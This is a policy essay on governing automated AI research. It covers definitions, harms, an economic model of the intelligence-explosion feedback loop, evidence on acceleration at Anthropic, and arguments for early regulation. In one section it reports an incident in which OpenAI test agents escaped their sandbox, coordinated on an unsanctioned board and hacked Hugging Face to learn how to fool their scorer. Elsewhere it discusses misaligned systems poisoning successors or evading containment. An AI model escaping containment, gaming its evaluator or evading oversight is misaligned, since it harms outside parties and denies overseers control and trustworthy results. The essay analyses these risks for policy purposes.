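# Governing automated AI research before its risks are confirmed

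## What is automated AI research, and why is it hard to govern?

Automated AI research, also called automated AI R&D, is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development (coding, running experiments, choosing what to try) with little human involvement. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, already give a large share of this work to their own systems, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Nobody yet knows whether this will make AI progress much faster, but companies and governments have to decide now what to do about it. Governments have little information to go on, because most of the work happens out of sight inside a few companies.

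The idea is decades old. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would cause an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two views of what the companies are now doing. Some observers think it is the start of the process Good described, while others think the companies are just using better tools, as when spreadsheets replaced paper.

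### The steps of AI research

Suppose a team wants its next model to make fewer mistakes with long legal contracts. Someone suggests that the training data may have too few long documents. Someone writes code to collect more of them and to change the training procedure. The team first tests the change on a small model, because a full training run can take months and ties up a lot of computing hardware. If the small model improves, the team includes the change in the full run. The team then evaluates the new model for skill and safety, and someone decides whether to keep the change, drop it, or use the computing power for something else.

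Toner and colleagues sort such work by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and investigate unexpected results, while research engineers write the code, monitor the runs and fix bugs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides the work more finely, into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate). The list comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, which found the standard American catalogue of occupations too vague for the purpose. For example, the catalogue's first task for computer research scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software.

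AI can play a larger or smaller part in any of these steps. In an assisted step, a person does the work and uses AI as a tool. In a delegated step, a person sets the goal, an agent does the work, and the person checks the result. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to work through a many-step task on its own. In a fully automated step, no person sets the goal or checks the result.

| Step | Assisted | Delegated | Fully automated |
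|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | A researcher asks a chatbot for suggestions | Agents propose hypotheses for a problem that a researcher chose | AI systems choose the problem too |
| Code | A programmer pastes in snippets from a chatbot | An agent writes and tests the whole change; a person reviews it | AI systems write, review and merge the change |
| Experiment | A researcher runs it and uses AI to read the results | An agent runs trial after trial toward a set goal | AI systems decide which trials are worth running |
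| Training run | Engineers use AI to look for faults | Agents watch and repair the run; engineers take the hard cases | AI systems start, adjust and end the run |
| Evaluation | People write the tests; a model grades some answers | Agents build tests to a person's specification | AI systems decide what to test and what counts as a pass |
| Next decision | A manager reads an AI-written summary | AI recommends; a manager approves | AI systems set the agenda and divide up the computing power |

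The right-hand column is mostly hypothetical. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, finds that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Delegation, however, is already ordinary practice. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer pointed Claude at the problem with little explanation, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure setting, which would normally take two or three days. In another case, agents designed every experiment in a study of an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules,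 and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

Delegation can gradually become automation without anyone deciding that it should. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of the code. Reviewers under this pressure may start to approve changes without really reading them, so that human review is still required but no one is checking the code.

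### Automation, self-improvement and explosion

Automated AI research is AI research done by AI systems. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. People often confuse these three ideas, partly because each could lead to the next.

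The term "recursive self-improvement" causes the most confusion because companies use it for both partial and fully autonomous loops of AI improving AI, as the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* explains. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argues there that a kind of self-improvement has gone on for years, because researchers use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says it is not there yet. If a law took effect "when recursive self-improvement begins," a court could find that it took effect years ago under Thickstun's definition, or that it has not yet taken effect under Anthropic's.

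In the feedback loop behind the idea of an explosion, an AI system that can do research adds to the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's computing hardware could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The larger workforce finds improvements in algorithms, data and code, and these produce a system that does research better, or more cheaply, so that the company can run more copies of it. This enlarges the workforce again, and the next improvement comes sooner.

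Technology has long had feedback loops, such as better chips powering better tools for designing chips. The loop in automated AI research would depend less on people. It would also run faster, because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas a better chip must first be manufactured.

Several things could slow progress. Ideas get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. Experiments need computing power, training needs data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and long training runs can't be sped up much. If these constraints are strong enough, a company could automate all of its research and still see progress fade. Progress could also speed up a good deal while people continue to choose its direction, and Anthropic thinks this is probably where things are heading. Some academics think the subject is oversold. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute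 of Technology called it a "hype train" in a post that Scientific American quoted.

### Harms and benefits

Chan and colleagues are a group of more than twenty that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI and Anthropic. They describe three ways an intelligence explosion could cause harm.

One risk is that AI capabilities outrun society's defences. Defences often depend on slow physical work that threats don't require. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by copying itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine. A model that is good at biology might also arrive before the safeguards against its misuse. The paper suggests that attack and defence could keep pace with each other in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, though slow organisations might still hold defenders back. That qualification looks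 important because Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and that patching them fast enough then became the bottleneck.

Human oversight of research could also weaken. People who take less part in the work have fewer chances to catch problems, and in time they lose the expertise to recognise them. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to produce fewer outputs that people can read and to leave less time for reading them, while competition pushes companies to move fast. This is most worrying if the systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. A misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors, in Chan and colleagues' word, or get around the measures meant to contain it. In the worst case, this could lead to permanent loss of control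 and even human extinction. An outside attacker could also exploit weak oversight. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later systems.

The remaining route is the concentration of power. Checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no one can plan and act far better than everyone else. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this might threaten to strike first. A group with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key officials. In the longer run, automating the functions of a state would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be autocrat needs.

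These routes depend on an explosion to different degrees. AI would outrun defences or upset the balance of power only if it improved very fast or one actor pulled far ahead. But oversight can weaken even at today's pace of progress, because people hand over more of the work to AI. So a government that doubts there will be an explosion at all still has some reason to care how companies supervise their research agents.

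Chan and colleagues acknowledge that all of this is uncertain. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society time to respond. Capabilities might also spread among many people and organizations, which would preserve checks on power.

Faster research could also bring medical cures and new manufacturing technologies years or decades sooner. OpenAI expects it to lower the cost of advanced AI for people everywhere, and argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, working on better defences and on the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). But OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. The delays that slow down vaccines would also hold up many of the benefits. Anthropic concedes that more intelligence cannot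 reveal what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed.

### Use before release

Product regulation mostly applies when a product reaches the public. A regulator examines a drug before doctors may prescribe it and collects reports of side effects afterwards. This approach suits chatbots reasonably well, since the harm they do usually involves a user. But an AI system that does research can have its largest effect during internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model in its own operations. This often happens before public release, and sometimes the model is never released.

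Toner and colleagues found that researchers often begin to work with new models before the public gets them. A model can therefore help to build its successor, and that successor another, before either is released. If research accelerates, the gap between the best public systems and the best internal ones may widen, and an enormous speed-up could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to act in the outside world. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI companies do not systematically report how much of their research AI systems do, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much AI-generated ideas contribute to better models. Current reporting laws cover internal research use incompletely at best.

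An incident in July 2026 illustrates how much can happen inside a company before anyone notices. OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking skills and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. The agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI did not know about it until a week later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

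Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system that had reached some internal datasets and credentials. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face did not know which model powered the agents. On July 17 OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's internal monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19. The company found evidence implicating its own agents on July 20 and told the public on July 21.

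In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The team did discover it, but three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the incident. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, outsiders would have had nothing to detect. A week later, OpenAI added that the more capable of the models involved was an internal research prototype never intended for public release, so a rule that took effect on release would not have covered it.

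The agents were taking a hacking test, not doing AI research, so the episode is only indirect evidence about how well OpenAI supervises research agents. It is better evidence about how slowly facts about such incidents become public. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that OpenAI had promised a technical report after AI executives called for more detail, but had given no date. The report appeared on August 26, alongside an analysis by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The two groups studied about 1,300 agent transcripts that OpenAI supplied and identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of those agents later joined the attack.

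METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke in to get the answers to the test, but METR and Redwood found that they could already produce answers. Forlini reports that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, although the activity that led up to the attack began in May.

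## How strong is the evidence that AI progress will accelerate?

Whether AI systems will take over AI research is a separate question from whether that would speed up AI progress. Most of the evidence on automation comes from tests of AI agents, while the evidence on acceleration comes mostly from economic models fitted to limited data and, very recently, from measurements inside one company.

### Can AI systems do the research?

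The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks, and calculates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Chan and colleagues note that this length doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend holds, AI systems will manage tasks that take an expert several months by mid-2028, and many AI research projects take no longer than that.

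However, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level the best models had already reached. Projections of months-long tasks in 2028 therefore extend far beyond the range METR considers reliable. A 50% success rate is also a low bar for work that nobody checks. METR has also made a simple forecast in which AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. How much that would change depends on the remaining tasks, because even a small one that only people can do might hold up everything else.

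Most tests of research agents use tasks that can be scored automatically, such as making a small model train faster, but much research can't be scored that way. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tried to test agents on this kind of research. It took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional credit for computing hardware and access to the web. The human researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

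The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those the human authors took, but they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They consulted AI reviewers through dozens of rounds of revision. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

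Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the result. Companies have since released stronger models, though Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

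Some earlier results look better for the agents. An automated system called AI Scientist-v2 wrote a paper that scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop, though it was one of three that the system's makers submitted. Kirgis and colleagues point out that peer review is very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again.

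AI systems can already do much of the engineering in AI research, and Anthropic now rates 26% of its research work as led by Claude. There is much weaker evidence that AI systems can choose a good question or notice that an approach has failed, but nobody has shown that this gap will last.

### A model of the feedback loop

Suppose that AI systems do learn to do all of it. Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation to ask what happens next:

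dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, meaning how capable and efficient AI systems are on a given stock of hardware, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the research team stays the same size, the percentage growth rate of A halves each time A doubles.

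While people do the research, E is roughly a headcount. After full automation the researchers are themselves software, so if the software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many of them. Chan and colleagues therefore set E = kA, where k is a constant. (They make the same assumption for gains in capability, and admit that it is questionable there.) Putting kA in place of E gives

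dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on the right is positive, so the growth rate rises as A rises. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as A rises. Economists usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, fades when r is below 1, and continues at a steady percentage rate when r is exactly 1.

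Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged over the three, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Because λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, about the time software improvements now take to double training efficiency. The second doubling takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine doublings gives a total of about 17 months. At that pace, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

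But the estimates of r are very uncertain. In one of the three subfields, the 90% credible interval (the range that should contain the true value with 90% probability) runs from 0.73 to 2.09. If r is 0.73 and β is still 1.01, then λ is 0.74 and each doubling takes about 21% longer than the one before.

| | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 24% shorter | the same | 21% longer |
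| Doublings in the first 17 months | 9 | almost 4 | about 3 |
| Time for nine doublings | 17 months | 40 months | 8 years |
| Pace after nine doublings | more than 10 times the starting pace | unchanged | less than a fifth of the starting pace |

All three columns assume full automation. In another subfield the interval extends down to 0.38, and it stays above 1 only in the third. The central estimates suggest acceleration, but the data don't rule out a slowdown.

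The estimate of 17 months is also less certain than the finding that progress speeds up. The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference between λ and β determines how fast. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, which is odd. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (by the philosopher Toby Ord, 2026) use nearly the same equation but cap λ at 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 1 and r still at 1.39, progress reaches the tenfold pace after about 23 months rather than 17.

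### Why the estimates of r may be wrong

Chan and colleagues give several reasons to distrust the estimates. The most worrying one suggests that the estimates of r are too high, because the historical data come from years when computing power grew very fast. Some software improvements, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), help mainly at large scale, so part of what looks like software progress may have depended on the growth in hardware. If an automated workforce had only a fixed stock of chips, r could be lower than it was in the past.

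Other gaps suggest that estimates of r are too low. Most leave out improvements made after an AI system's initial training, and better tools for it to use. The model also treats a more capable system as equivalent to a larger number of researchers, although one brilliant researcher may achieve what no number of mediocre ones could.

The remaining problems could make the figure too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill estimated research labour by counting people who had published in a field, a rough proxy for the staff of a few secretive companies. They measured how efficiently models are trained, but the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently models run, and nobody knows whether the two have similar returns. Economists have also tested such equations mostly on industries that grow by a few percent a year, rather than on one whose output doubles in months.

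### What could hold progress back

The equation includes labour and ideas but leaves out everything else that research needs. Researchers argue most about computing power, or compute, because testing new ideas takes experiments that need it. A company with a million automated researchers and no new chips could keep making progress if the researchers made up for scarce hardware by designing smaller experiments and choosing them better. But if every promising idea needed a test close to the size of a full training run, most of the researchers would be waiting for compute.

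Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, labour can largely replace compute, and the condition for an explosion is again that λ exceeds β. When σ is below 1, a shortage of compute limits what any amount of labour can do, so an explosion from software alone would require ideas to become easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI.

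Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Measured with raw compute, σ was 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are good substitutes. But frontier models also grew, so an experiment near the frontier became more expensive despite cheaper compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

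The same 27 observations thus support opposite conclusions, and Whitfill and Wu urge caution about both. Their figures for research compute were especially rough, because they relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't affect the calculation if the true ratio stayed constant, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

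The dispute is about how well small experiments predict results at large scale. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and automated researchers might get better at it. But Chan and colleagues also note that small experiments may reveal little about what works as frontier models keep growing.

Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, companies get around this by having models attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, then training the models on their successes. Much of AI research suits this method, because an agent can change a program and quickly see whether the change helped. Biology suits it less, because feedback comes from slow, expensive experiments. Cunningham and colleagues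 therefore think the near term is more likely to bring a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI systems get better at improving algorithms much faster than at everything else.

They also show how hard-to-automate tasks could end a burst of progress. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even making that process free would cut the total cost by only half, and progress would then stall until someone improved the other. The weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues found, such as poor judgement about which results matter, could plausibly cause such a stall.

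However, the set of tasks that only people can do may shrink. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the share of human-only tasks falls by a fixed percentage for every 1% improvement in technology, so progress gradually removes the tasks that slow it down. The model leaves out compute for training and experiments, so it can't show whether a hardware shortage would stop an intelligence explosion. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, there is no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

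Some steps also take time no matter how many researchers there are. Training a frontier model, for example, can take three months or more. Ord calls the time needed for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time". In the 17-month example, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months, a sign that the equation has stopped describing anything real. Ord proves that this can't happen if the generation time has a minimum, no matter how large the gains are.

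His result makes the example look harder to achieve, but it doesn't rule out a tenfold speed-up, because growth could still be faster than exponential. By the ninth doubling in the example, software quality doubles in about two weeks. If every improvement had to wait for a three-month training run, each new model would need to bring about six doublings at once. Companies could avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by making training faster, but nobody knows how much time either would save.

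### Has the acceleration begun?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep speeding up progress without more human staff or hardware, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI systems with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score for a model's performance across many benchmarks. By their figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must roughly triple research productivity, which requires about 15% more productivity per point.

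Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI coding tools. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The gain over those 16 points would have had to be more than ninefold to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

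On the other hand, 9% is an average over the whole period, and they think the gain per point has been rising. The threshold is uncertain too. It depends on r, the returns to research, here applied to all research inputs together. Cunningham and colleagues put r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to triple each year. If r were 1.39, as in Chan and colleagues' example, the threshold would fall to about 11%. So the calculation suggests that the loop can't yet sustain itself, but it gives little idea of how close the loop is to doing so.

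The index shows no recent speed-up. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to the 15 a year it had reported earlier. Use of AI research agents grew enormously over the same period, so this is some evidence that they have not already greatly sped up progress. But the models outsiders can test may lag behind the ones companies use internally.

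METR has since investigated progress inside Anthropic, and its findings are quite different. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi reports METR's main conclusion: capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR interprets the result as crossing a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework.

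The difference from Epoch's trend seems to come largely from unreleased models. thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, and otherwise continued at the same pace. METR's own staff apparently had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that claim, so outsiders cannot check it.

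A doubled pace doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because a company can speed up once without entering a loop that keeps speeding up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) explains that a graph of progress can't show whether such a loop exists, because more money, chips or staff can produce rapid progress without one, and a loop can become self-amplifying while its effects are still too small to see. Identifying one requires measuring how much each generation of models raises the productivity of research on the next, and how quickly that research is getting harder. METR's judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration is therefore more important than the doubling itself, but less certain. Burtsev adds that improvements passed between companies could make the whole industry self-amplifying even if no single company is, which a study of one company would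 miss.

### What the experts expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI systems would progress from coding assistants to autonomous developers, but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies.

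The sample probably overstates how worried the profession is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most declined or didn't reply. They found ten of the participants through personal networks and recommendations, and chose seven because they had written on related subjects. A person can also call something a severe risk without thinking it likely. Still, all but two participants were comfortable discussing an explosion as if it were the natural consequence of automation, which remains uncertain in the economic models.

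A METR study from August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found fairly cautious forecasts for the growth of effective compute, a measure combining hardware with the efficiency of algorithms. The median expert gave a 20% chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) gave an 8% chance. By May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic was giving a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

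The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has both lengthened and shortened its timelines. In April 2025 it published a scenario in which AI automates coding in 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year. At the end of December 2025 it pushed its forecast for automated coding into the 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, it shortened its timelines.

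In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees with the direction of that update but puts the chance of a system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, presumably lower than the Project's own figure. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, went further in his response to the same report, predicting very rapid progress, with a possible takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months, and calling for a pause. The report was important new evidence, but these forecasts rely heavily on one investigation of one company, and a small error in the estimated rate of acceleration can shift the forecast dates by years.

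At the other end, some researchers expect AI to have effects no larger or faster than those of the internet. Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions this view but doesn't choose between it and the faster scenarios. The researchers conservatively estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and think this could continue until the end of the decade. They also say that the current approach to AI may reach its natural limits by then, and that nobody knows when the obstacles to automated research will start to matter.

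## Why act before the evidence is in?

The case for preparing now doesn't depend on showing that AI progress will accelerate. It rests on four premises:

1. An AI-driven acceleration could do severe harm, some of it permanent.
2. Confirmation that an acceleration is under way may come too late to be of use.
3. Laws, agencies and technical tools take a long time to build.
4. Some preparations are cheap.

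People can accept all four even if they think an acceleration is unlikely, and they can reject the conclusion even if they think one is likely, for instance because nobody yet knows what to prepare for.

### Too early or too late

The first International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If governments act on thin evidence, they may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for better evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may catch society unprepared, and some protections may no longer be possible.

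David Collingridge described a more general version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries depend on it and change has become slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission on the motor car in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

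The example is awkward for advocates of early regulation, because a government that had acted boldly on the commission's advice would have solved the wrong problem. Collingridge thought people should prefer choices they can easily correct, and should keep looking for mistakes, rather than try harder to predict the future.

Early choices about a technology can be hard to undo. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, uses the early internet to show how initial design and policy decisions limit later ones. It concludes that developers and policymakers should assess risks while a technology is still taking shape.

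AI companies have data on how much of their research AI systems do and how fast their models improve, so governments could fill some of the gaps in their knowledge by asking for it. Governments in the early 1900s didn't have this option with the motor car, because nobody had data on the effects of mass car ownership.

### Could the harm be permanent?

Society could recover from some possible harms. Companies can patch software after a wave of cyberattacks, and governments can support people who lose their jobs. It would be much harder to regain control of AI systems that had spread outside their developer's computers, or to remove a government that no longer needed the cooperation of its officials and soldiers.

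It is plausible but unproven that an acceleration would lead to such outcomes, and the evidence is mostly theoretical. Chan and colleagues, who take these outcomes seriously, concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval all take time.

If some harm would be permanent, there is an extra reason for caution, which Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in a 1974 paper on environmental preservation. Suppose a government is deciding whether to develop a wild valley. If it waits, it can still develop the valley later, but if it develops the valley and then learns how valuable the wilderness was, it can't undo the decision. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value of its own, which economists call option value. A calculation that treats the decision as now or never leaves this value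 out.

Suppose a company could greatly expand its automated research today. To use invented numbers, there is an 80% chance that this brings a benefit of 40 and a 20% chance that it causes permanent harm of 100. Expanding now is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 12 on average, so it looks worthwhile. But suppose a year of safety research would reveal whether expansion would cause the harm, and the delay would reduce the benefit to 35. The company would then expand only if it was safe, so waiting would be worth 0.8 × 35 = 28 on average.

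Waiting helps only if someone studies the danger during the pause and the company learns from it. If the company learns nothing that year, it faces the same risk for a smaller prize. The gamble is then worth 0.8 × 35 − 0.2 × 100 = 8, less than if the company had gone ahead at once.

Delay can also do permanent harm, as when patients die waiting for a drug. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) that AI that is better at designing dangerous chemicals could also find new materials, and that every frontier company's safety strategy relies on increasingly capable AI to monitor agents and do safety research. A ban on using AI to improve AI would therefore also give up some safety. Option value favors reversible measures, so it counts against a regulation that nobody can repeal.

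### Would confirmation come in time?

In the one real example so far, confirmation took about 13 months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR dates the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic to October 2025. METR published this finding on November 5, 2026.

Even then, the evidence was inconclusive. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also thinks factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger part in late 2025.

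Outsiders can't resolve these doubts. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, but it means the public may never see proof, however long it waits.

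Anthropic had trouble deciding whether it had crossed its own threshold, even with access to its own data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have passed the company's early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic based that decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A government that required observed effects before acting would have waited longer than Anthropic did.

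Late confirmation can still come in time to act. A doubled pace is far from an intelligence explosion, people still direct the research at Anthropic, and nobody has linked a catastrophe to those 13 months. Ball thinks the episode shows only "weak recursion", his term for using AI as a tool to make better AI. He sees almost no evidence of "strong recursion", which is fully autonomous. If he is right that strong recursion is the real danger, METR's warning came early.

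However, Ball expects that weak recursion could make capabilities advance faster over the next year than ever before and considerably raise the risks from the best systems, so he supports embedded evaluators, audits and the disclosure of incidents. He disagrees with people who are more alarmed mainly about whether to restrict research, and much less about whether to monitor it.

### How long do laws take?

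Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that legislation moves more slowly than AI, which could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years that Congress can take to act. The laws that governments have already passed give a more exact measure of the delay.

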